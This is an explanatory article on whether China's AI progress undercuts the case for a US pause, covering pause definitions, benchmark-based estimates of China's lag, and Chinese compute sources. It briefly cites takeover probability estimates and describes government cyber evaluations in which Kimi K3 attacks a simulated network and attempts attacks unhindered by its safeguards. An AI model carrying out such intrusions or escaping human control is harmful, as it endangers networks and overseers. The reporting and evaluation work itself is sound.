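# China's frontier AI progress and the case for or against a US pause

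## What does the argument about China and an AI pause claim?

An AI pause is a halt to the development of more capable AI models by one or more countries. The idea became widely known in March 2023, when more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts asked all AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Supporters want time to learn how to control systems that increasingly act on their own, and to keep people from using them for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Opponents in the United States often answer that China would take the lead in the meantime. House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium in September 2026 "because then we will lose our edge to China", according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026).

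The Chinese company DeepSeek made that answer more persuasive with its R1 model in January 2025, and another Chinese company, Moonshot, did so again with Kimi K3 in July 2026. AP's *Chinese AI Model Takes U.S. by Surprise* (2026) likened the reaction to Kimi K3 to the DeepSeek panic. That same month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier", which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes as a request for an international framework able to slow development. By September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were also calling for slower progress.

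### Models, compute and the companies that build them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It answers questions, writes software and uses software tools to carry out long tasks. A very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, determines how it responds. Training sets those numbers and requires compute, meaning computing power, which comes from data centres full of specialised chips.

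Developers train a model in two stages. During pretraining, the model predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text, and the training program adjusts the model's weights after each error. During post-training, developers teach the model to reason, write code and use tools, largely by letting it attempt a task many times, scoring the attempts and shifting the weights towards whatever scored well. Pretraining used to take most of the compute. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining's share of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute fell from 67% in early 2024 to a projected 7% by late 2026, while post-training's rose from about 5% to 55%.

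A finished model also needs compute each time someone uses it, a process called inference. A company can stop training and continue inference, so existing chatbots would keep running if development halted. Chips matter to the dispute because each step up in ability takes several times as much compute as the last, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out. The US restricts China's access to advanced chips for this reason, and in November 2026 it extended the restrictions to chips in overseas data centres.

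The main American developers are OpenAI (maker of the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta and xAI (Grok). In China, DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi) and Zhipu, also called Z.ai (GLM), specialise in AI and are small by American standards. DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025, by Qian's figures. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are internet companies with large businesses outside AI. Alibaba and Tencent have also invested in Moonshot.

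OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights (trained parameters) of their leading models private and sell access over the internet. Several Chinese developers publish theirs, so anyone with the hardware can run and modify these "open-weight" models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026), and the download is about 1.56 terabytes, according to News Anyway's *Kimi K3 AI Model Rattles Markets and Splits Expert Opinion* (2026). Three days after the launch, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Because the weights were published, other companies could serve the model from their own machines. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, sees this as the commercial logic of giving away a top-tier model. No government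 can recall published weights, so a pause of any kind would leave the published Chinese models in circulation.

### Four things people call a pause

Most prominent campaigners want an international halt, in which China and the United States both stop developing more capable models and each can verify that the other has stopped. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue in which an opponent cannot hear the word "bilateral", collects their statements. The campaign group PauseAI asks for a treaty and says China must sign it. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky wants major powers to declare that they are willing to stop, with enough of them taking part that none falls behind. David Krueger, who spoke at recent pause protests, would start with a conditional promise from company leaders, then seek one from the United States and China, and then a wider agreement.

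Very few people advocate a halt by the United States alone, and the dialogue's author challenges opponents to name one. The challenge is a little too confident, because AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for domestic regulation, includes a temporary federal ban on improving frontier models, including unreleased ones. The government could enforce the ban by making companies spend all their compute on serving outside customers. The group treats the ban as a stopgap until rules that let training resume can replace it, and would skip it altogether if dangerous capabilities looked far enough away. It would still be a halt by one country, and its backers think it could be worthwhile even if China does not join.

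Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Amodei (2026) says explicitly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it does not mean halting model training. In one version from AI Futures Project, companies would reserve at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving about 5% for making models more capable. In another, companies could use an AI model in their research only if it had finished training at least some months earlier, perhaps nine.

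In a release delay, a developer withholds a finished model from the public for longer, usually for safety tests, while continuing development. Something close to this has already happened in the United States. Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 out of service for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and OpenAI delayed the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials examined the system's capabilities, as Fortune (2026) reported. Both companies could keep working on their next models throughout.

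### The argument in four premises

Politicians tend to give the argument in a sentence. Spelled out, and directed at a halt by the United States alone, it has four premises:

1. The American lead is small.
2. China would not slow down if the United States did.
3. China would therefore overtake the United States.
4. That outcome would be worse than the danger that the pause would reduce.

From these it follows that the United States should not pause. Take away any one of them and it no longer follows.

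Analysts usually measure the lead as a lag, meaning the time since the leading country's models first reached the level of the trailing country's best current model. ChinaTalk puts China's lag at six to seven months. Whether that is small depends on how long the United States intends to pause. With a five-year lead, American companies could pause for one year and still be well ahead when they resumed, whatever China did.

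People have argued since at least 2023 that China would continue developing AI if the US paused. That year, Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots* quoted a Microsoft executive who did not believe "for a moment" that Chinese institutions would slow down because Americans had chosen to. More recently, The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* quoted Gao Wen, director of the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and a member of a national advisory committee on AI, as saying "Development is paramount". His remark is fair evidence of what senior Chinese experts think, but weaker evidence of how the Chinese government would respond to an actual US pause. Gao was responding to essays by two chief executives, and he favoured restrictions on systems that could rewrite their own goals. If China slowed down as much as the US did, the US would keep its lead.

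The argument that China would overtake the United States during a pause assumes that the American lead is small, that China would not pause too, that Chinese developers could keep progressing without new American models to learn from, and that the pause would last longer than they need to catch up. Some of their progress comes from distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. For this reason, AI Futures Project expects that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States paused, although it estimates the current lead at about four to eight months. The group adds that American companies could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. This assumes that Washington would see the threat coming and that the companies could restart quickly, and both assumptions are open to doubt.

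The last premise is a comparison, though people often state only one side of it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes an essay against safety regulation in which the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". In a May 2026 paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic warns of a world in which authoritarian governments shape the rules for AI and the best models make large-scale automated repression possible. Others doubt that a lead is worth so much. An essay in Lawfare describes a competition with no finish line and only minimal rewards for a temporary lead. Nonzero argues that if hasty development throws American society into chaos while China stays stable, the United States has lost anyway.

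The risk of a Chinese lead has to be weighed against the danger of AI itself. AI Futures Project supposes, as an example, a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover if development runs at full speed through the most dangerous stage, and around 40% under a strict safety regime that still keeps the United States ahead. How much of the American lead a reader would give up to lower the risk depends on how likely they think a takeover is, ranging from a good deal if they accept numbers like these to none if they think it nearly impossible. The two risks are also connected, because a Chinese lead would be a catastrophe only if AI is extraordinarily powerful, which is also when the case for caution is strongest. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* observes that nobody came to rule the world by being first with electricity, and that being first with AI may matter as little if AI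 is a similarly ordinary technology.

The premise that China would not slow down concerns a pause by the United States alone, so it does not rule out an international agreement under which the American halt depends on a Chinese one. LawAI compares the situation to a footrace that both runners can agree to cancel, which makes running hard much less sensible than if winning and losing were the only outcomes. Opponents can still object that China would refuse to sign, or would sign and cheat, and that inspectors might not find out, but these claims need separate evidence. A government that declines to slow down as a favour to its rival might accept a deal that binds them both, particularly if it is behind, although a freeze would also keep it in second place.

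### A two-week halt and a ten-year halt

How long China would take to catch up depends on how much the United States slows down. Let *L* be the American lead, measured in months of progress at the American frontier's speed before the slowdown. Suppose that China, with fewer American advances to follow, moves at a fraction *r* of that speed, and the United States at a fraction *s*. China then catches up after *L* / (*r* − *s*) months, or never if *s* is at least as large as *r*. For a complete American halt, *s* is zero. AI Futures Project estimates a lead of four to eight months and about a year to close it, which implies an *r* between one third and two thirds. The table assumes a lead of seven months and an *r* of one half.

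| American slowdown | American speed (*s*) | Effect on a seven-month gap |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week halt | 0 | Shrinks by about a week |
| One-year halt | 0 | Shrinks to one month |
| Ten-year halt | 0 | Gone after 14 months |
| Pacing at a quarter of the old speed | 0.25 | Gone after 28 months |

The figures are illustrative, and *r* would change in practice, because the more American companies kept publishing and releasing, the more material Chinese developers could use.

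The argument that China would overtake the US during a pause fails if the pause lasts only two weeks. The US lead may be small, and China may be unwilling to slow down, but China would gain only half a month even if it advanced as fast as the American frontier ever has. That would not be enough to overtake the US. A stronger objection to such a short pause is to question what anyone could achieve in two weeks.

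In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a plan to stop training new frontier models for about ten years, which Nautilus discussed with two of them. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which can run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. If the United States did this alone while China kept its training chips, China could catch up within the decade by progressing at about 6% of the earlier US pace. Even a two-year US lead would not prevent China from catching up. If China carried on throughout a unilateral US halt of this length, it would almost certainly overtake the United States. A ten-year plan therefore has to include China or control the chips that China could train on, and the researchers do look to the chip supply chain, where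 a few companies hold near-monopolies.

The serious disagreement is about the measures in between, especially pacing and halts of some months. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead before unpaced Chinese projects pull ahead. AI Futures Project estimates that domestic pacing can gain at most a year or so if China does not regulate too, while an international agreement could gain years and potentially decades. The argument is weakest against a release delay, because American companies would keep developing at full speed and Chinese developers would wait longer for new models to copy.

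People also use the argument against much milder measures than these. When Kimi K3 came out, David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, blamed obstacles to new data centres, state regulation and the push for government approval of frontier models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote, as News Anyway reported. None of the three is a halt, and each would need its own estimate of how much it slows American companies. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety measures would have too little effect on the race to matter, and might even help America. Such estimates are of little use until someone says how large a lead would be enough. On a visit to Washington, Qian repeatedly heard that the United States should get further ahead so that it could be comfortable with pacing. Qian asked how far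 ahead was far enough and got no clear answer.

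## How far behind are China's best models?

Most estimates from 2026 put China's best models between four and eight months behind America's. In December, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put the lag at six and a half months across dozens of tests. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that David Sacks put it at six to nine months in June. But the article also cites Stanford's AI Index as suggesting that Chinese models have largely erased the American advantage, and in October analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence measured a gap of 3%.

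These claims conflict less than they seem to, because they express the gap in different units. A gap of a few per cent in test scores can correspond to half a year of progress. The gap in months matters more when considering a pause, because pausing means losing time.

### Turning test scores into months

A benchmark is a set of tasks, such as maths problems or software bugs to fix, with a scoring rule. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

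Epoch uses these scores to calculate a lag for each day. It takes the best Chinese model available that day and finds the last date on which the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag is the time since that date. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, it averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The maximum dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, by then 14 months old. Every model at the top of the index in those years was American.

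The table applies the method, without the one-point allowance, to the scores that Epoch AI had on 1 September 2026.

| Chinese model | Release | ECI | First American model to score higher | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, December 2024 | 1.1 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5.0 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 149.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8.5 months |
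| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 5.2 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | August 2026 | 156.4 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4.9 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | August 2026 | 155.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 6.2 months |

R1's lag of about a month is shorter than the four-month minimum in Epoch's own calculation, probably because Epoch has since re-estimated the older scores. If these numbers are right, the people who panicked in January 2025 had some reason to. But DeepSeek later fell further behind, and its V4 Pro lagged by more than eight months.

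The lag also depends heavily on the measurement date. On 15 July 2026 the best Chinese model was still Qwen3.7-Max, and China was seven months behind. Moonshot released Kimi K3 the next day, and the lag fell to 4.4 months. By 1 September no Chinese model had beaten Kimi K3, so the lag had grown to about six months. People usually ask how far behind China is just after a Chinese launch has surprised them, which is when the lag is shortest.

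Random error also makes the size of the gap uncertain. Epoch's 90% confidence interval for Kimi K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7. Even if the American scores were exact, Kimi K3 would have been seven months behind at its release with a score at the bottom of that range, and less than three months behind with a score at the top.

All these lags measure how long ago American models were at the level China's best models have reached today. The time China will need to reach the current American level can be longer or shorter. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the best Chinese model was at a level that American models had passed less than four months earlier, but it took eight months for a Chinese model, Zhipu's GLM-5.1, to match GPT-5. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, China was seven months behind by the first measure, and Alibaba matched Gemini 3 Pro six months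 later.

The two gaps are equal only if both countries advance at the same steady speed. 80,000 Hours roughly assumes this when it tells readers to expect China to match today's most powerful American models in about six months. If the US halted frontier development completely, the forward-looking gap would be the important one, because the American frontier would stop moving. Nobody can observe that gap in advance, and past values come from a period when Chinese developers could learn from a stream of new American models, partly through distillation.

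### Why eight points came out as four months

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. This is Epoch's most quoted figure from that year, and it is lower than its seven-month average. It is nearly a comparison between China and the United States, because almost all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. However, Alibaba has made some of its strongest Qwen models, such as Qwen3-Max, available only through an online service.

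The average gap over the same period was eight ECI points. The American frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so eight points should take

8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months.

Epoch got four months because it used a lenient test for whether an open model had caught up. ECI scores are estimates, so Epoch recalculated the whole index many times, each time from a random resample of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as level with an older closed model if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations, even if it scored lower in all the others. When Epoch instead required the open model's central score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. Most of the remaining difference between six and seven months is probably due to uneven progress, since the frontier advances in jumps and 14 points a year is only its average rate.

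Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Under the strict rule it lags by five months, counted from the release of the higher-scoring Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. If the 5% rule treats Kimi K2.6 as matching both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro, the lag would be about two and a half months, counted from OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3 Codex in February 2026.

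One can therefore be fairly confident that American models have been better for at least four months, but six or seven months is closer to a best guess. The drop from seven months to four doesn't show that China caught up in early 2026, because Epoch used a different rule for each figure. Epoch's previous comparison of open and closed models, from October 2025, gave three months, so the gap has widened slightly by that measure.

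Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, reached a similar figure from different data. METR, a research organisation, scores models by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take humans. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla fitted trends to those scores and estimated in September 2026 that open models trailed closed ones by 4.4 months. It also found that the task length for open models was doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 for closed ones, which would mean the gap is closing. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy.

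### Tests that developers could not prepare for

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and concluded that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. The evaluation used nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of the nine were not public. Developers can train for a public benchmark, deliberately or by accident, because its questions and answers circulate on the internet, and government testers can avoid this by keeping some tasks private.

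CAISI combined the results with item response theory, a technique that psychologists developed for exams. The theory gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the successes and failures. In the simple version that CAISI chose, a model gets no more credit for a hard task than for an easy one from the same benchmark. CAISI gave each of its five subjects equal weight, plotted abilities against release dates and measured the distance between the Chinese and American trends.

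On CAISI's scale, 400 points correspond to ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds. The results on individual benchmarks varied much more than the overall score suggests:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (competition maths) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| FrontierScience (expert science questions) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
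| SWE-Bench Verified (software bugs) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (translating programs, not public) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

DeepSeek's own evaluation put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The table shows how the choice of benchmarks could produce both results. V4 Pro beats Opus 4.6 in competition maths and expert science, but trails it by 16 or 17 percentage points on the two private benchmarks. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, while CAISI committed to its list before it had the results.

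Epoch's scores also place V4 Pro just below GPT-5, which supports CAISI's assessment of that model. But Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released four days before V4 Pro, scored slightly higher on the ECI and was only five months behind, so the scores don't support eight months as the lag for China as a whole that spring. CAISI described V4 Pro only as the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and there may have been better ones it hadn't tested.

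CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), jointly tested Kimi K3 within a week of its launch, though only on hacking. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 performed significantly below the leading American models but above GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking.

One of the joint tests, ExploitBench, contains 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. A model has to turn each vulnerability into a working attack, and earns partial credit for intermediate steps. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. The best American models reached it on 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities on average, and Kimi K3 on none.

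In the other test, the models attacked a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 got to step 17, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the leading American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest American models completed it in six and seven out of ten. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result shows that Kimi K3 can break into small, weakly defended networks once someone gives it a foothold.

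The two institutes did not convert these results into a lag in months, but Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* did so for a later Chinese model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, using a version of Epoch's index that covers only hacking. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on that index, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

The practical gap may be smaller for someone worried about attacks. The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards off to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

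### How a small gap in points can hide a long gap in time

Bloomberg Intelligence measures the gap between US and Chinese models using scores from LiveBench, a public ranking of language models. It put the gap at 10% to 15% over the year to mid-2026, then at 9% in May and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported that the gap had fallen to 3% by October, when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had scored 81.1 and Anthropic's leading model 83.4.

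A given percentage gap in scores doesn't correspond to a fixed number of months. On 1 September, Kimi K3 had 157.3 ECI points and the American leader, Claude Fable 5, had 162.5. That gap, too, is about 3% of the leader's score, and it corresponded to a lag of six months. Converting the LiveBench gap into months would require knowing how long the American leaders took to gain their last 2.3 points. That can take a long time near the top of a benchmark, because the few tasks still unsolved are the hardest.

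Under CAISI's formula, the same advantage in ability can produce a small gap in scores on an easy test and a large one on a harder test. If all the tasks on a test are equally hard and DeepSeek V4 Pro solves 96% of them, its odds of success are 24 to 1. A model with GPT-5.5's advantage would have 14 times those odds and solve 99.7%, a gap of less than four percentage points. If the tasks were harder and V4 Pro solved 32%, the stronger model would solve 87%, a gap of 55 points. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, so the contrast is less extreme, but it still appears in CAISI's results. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by three points in competition maths and by 39 in hacking.

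The gap can therefore look almost any size, depending on the benchmark. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues against judging all models by a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark is a product of its time. On an old benchmark, followers appear to catch up simply because the leaders have no tasks left to solve. But the paper also argues that, while nobody did economically valuable work with R1, the newer Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks from which Anthropic earns its money.

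The gap is also hard to track over time on the index compiled by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, because its tests change. Tom's Hardware, citing a Mozilla study, reported that the best open model trailed the closed leader by only three points in data up to 1 September. Artificial Analysis then switched to a different set of tests, so its later scores are not directly comparable with that gap. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months.

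*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, found that Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. These counts are a poor measure of the gap because they give narrow wins and heavy defeats equal weight, and because Moonshot picked the benchmarks. Comparing Kimi K3 with Opus 4.8 also understates the gap, since Opus 4.8 was never the best American model and OpenAI had released a better one in March. Kimi K3 had almost exactly the same ECI score as Opus 4.8, which was only seven weeks old, so that comparison alone would suggest China is less than two months behind.

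Chinese models can still nearly match American ones on particular jobs. Bloomberg Businessweek asked seven American and Chinese models to build a website for a fictional coffee shop, and most of them produced a fully working site, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026). Because most models passed, the test cannot rank them, but a shopkeeper who wants a website does not need a ranking. The job cost $48.99 with Claude Fable 5, $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max. OpenAI's budget model did it for $4.35, so low prices are not unique to Chinese models.

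One of the customers in that article, Ben Cera, cut his company's monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a model from the Shanghai company MiniMax. He added that he would use Anthropic if cost were no problem. Customers can choose Chinese models as often as American ones even when the Chinese models are clearly less capable, and arguments about a pause mostly concern the ability of the very best models. Qian thinks people confuse what customers buy with what models can do, and so still believe China is catching up even though evaluations over the past year have consistently shown it behind.

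### Errors in both directions

Some features of these measurements make China look further behind than it is. A model's score depends on the software around it, the instructions it gets and the amount of text it may produce while working. CAISI gave every model the same software and budget in its agent tests, which is fair in one sense but may suit some models better than others. It notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators' for such reasons. CAISI did run V4 Pro with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own result on one science benchmark, so a crude error is unlikely. There is less evidence on Kimi K3. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited the two institutes to a selection of tests, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone.

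The American frontier on the ECI also includes OpenAI's "Pro" models, which use more compute for each answer and cost more. Without them, the first American model above Kimi K3 would be GPT-5.5, from April 2026, and Kimi K3's lag at release would fall from 4.4 months to 2.8. Including the Pro models makes sense for measuring what American companies can achieve, but less sense for comparing the models most customers use, which are cheaper.

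CAISI is part of the US government, which regards China as its main rival in AI. Outsiders cannot inspect CAISI's private test items, and it had not yet published a full description of PortBench when it released the V4 Pro results. Its incentives are mixed, since a large American lead makes US policy look good while a small one helps officials who want tighter controls on China. A better reason to take its estimate seriously is that Epoch, which has no government role, matched V4 Pro with the same American model using mostly public data. British testers also worked with CAISI on the Kimi K3 evaluation.

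Other errors make China look closer than it is. Epoch reports that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and suspects that their developers optimise harder for the public ones. If so, an index that relies on public results will overstate the models' ability. CAISI's results for V4 Pro fit this explanation, but the private tests were also among the harder ones, where a weaker model would fall behind anyway.

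The largest unknown is what the companies have not released. Epoch and CAISI can date an American advance only from the day a model comes out, and American companies sometimes hold their best models back for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Chinese companies also take time to release finished models, so the published lag is off by the difference between the two delays. If American companies wait three months and Chinese companies one, the true lag is two months longer than the published one. Nobody outside the companies knows the actual delays, and they probably vary from model to model.

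A halt on all development would start from the labs' internal models, so the extra US lead from unreleased models would matter. If the lead were nine months instead of seven, and China advanced at half the speed the US had before the halt, China would need 18 months to catch up instead of 14. If a government restricted only public releases, the lag between released models would better reflect what Chinese and American customers can use.

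## How much computing power do Chinese developers have?

How quickly China could catch up during a US pause depends partly on how many chips its developers can use. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put the total for 2026 at the equivalent of 4.6 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. About a million of these were in data centres outside China. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that Anthropic alone was using roughly 1.2 million at the end of 2025.

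Analysts add up a mixed stock of chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak number of 8-bit calculations per second by that of the H100, a chip Nvidia released in 2022. The unit ignores memory, which often limits how fast a chip can run a finished model (inference). Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, counts as only 0.15 of an H100, yet ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes it as arguably better than the H100 at inference. Chinese companies own about 1.5 million H20s, so totals in H100-equivalents probably understate how many customers those companies can serve.

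### Bought, rented, smuggled and home-made

ChinaTalk's April 2026 count is the most detailed public breakdown of where the chips come from. It mostly covers chips delivered by the end of 2025.

| Source of compute | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented in foreign data centres | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Chinese brands | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
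| Bought legally from American companies | 463,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable, because the sellers are public companies that report their sales. It includes about 198,000 A100s bought before the first US restrictions in October 2022, then a series of weaker chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules, ending with the H20. It excludes the H200, which Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell to China under licence since January 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*, Beijing withheld approval for a shipment of about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong because it wants companies to buy Chinese chips. An H200 does about as many calculations per second as an H100, so that shipment alone would have provided more computing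 power than everything in the table's legal row. Part of China's chip shortage therefore results from its own government's decision, although Nvidia has since stopped shipping the H200 to China.

Chinese companies have also bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. The cards are mostly useful for simpler jobs, such as processing a user's input before the model starts to answer.

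When a Chinese developer rents chips, they stay in a foreign data centre and the developer uses them over the internet. Most of the known capacity is in Johor, the part of Malaysia next to Singapore. ChinaTalk's November article, drawing on Epoch AI's data, finds that three sites there hold about 94% of the tracked overseas compute linked to Chinese tenants. The sites in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026.

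Rented chips matter more than their number suggests, since they tend to be new and sit in large clusters. Distance probably doesn't prevent Chinese developers from using them for large training runs, because during training the chips mainly exchange data with each other, inside one building. ChinaTalk doubted this in an April article, citing the delay in sending data over long distances. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models primarily on rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Moonshot also relies heavily on overseas centres, the consultant Paul Triolo told Lin (*US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*).

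Nobody outside the industry has a good estimate of how much computing power Chinese developers rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 are commercially available to rent, so Chinese developers could be renting much more than has been found. ChinaTalk's two estimates of the rented total are also hard to reconcile. They rose only from 1.03 million in April to 1.2 million in November, yet the tracked sites alone added 700,000 during the year. Either the April figure was too high, or it included many small rentals that the November figure leaves out.

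Smuggling is just as hard to measure. In Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch got there in two ways:

- It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say smugglers diverted or that have gone missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then discounted this for false allegations and failed shipments, and scaled it up on the assumption that about a quarter of diversion comes to light. The median was 530,000.
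- It multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells, then added an allowance for buyers who avoid dealers. The median was 700,000.

Epoch's combined estimate is higher than ChinaTalk's 452,000 partly because Epoch assumes more chips (466,000 against 378,000) and partly because it assumes more powerful ones. Epoch assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, whose B200 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. A single court case can change these estimates considerably. After prosecutors charged people at the server maker Supermicro over a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of chips, ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

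Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100-equivalents from Chinese brands. But many of these chips are Chinese only in design. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites an estimate that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made more than 2 million processor dies (the silicon pieces that do the calculating) for Huawei's Ascend 910B and shipped them to Huawei's shell companies despite US restrictions. The Huawei chips in ChinaTalk's count would need about 1.9 million dies, because each newer 910C contains two. Chinese factories certainly made some of these dies, but the stock of Huawei chips is weak evidence of how many China can make without Taiwan.

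### Why the published shares disagree

IFP attributes nearly a quarter of China's compute to remote access and another fifth to smuggling, according to the Hindustan Times. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, told The Straits Times that overseas data centres supply roughly 30% of the country's compute. ChinaTalk put that share at more than a third in April and about a fifth in November.

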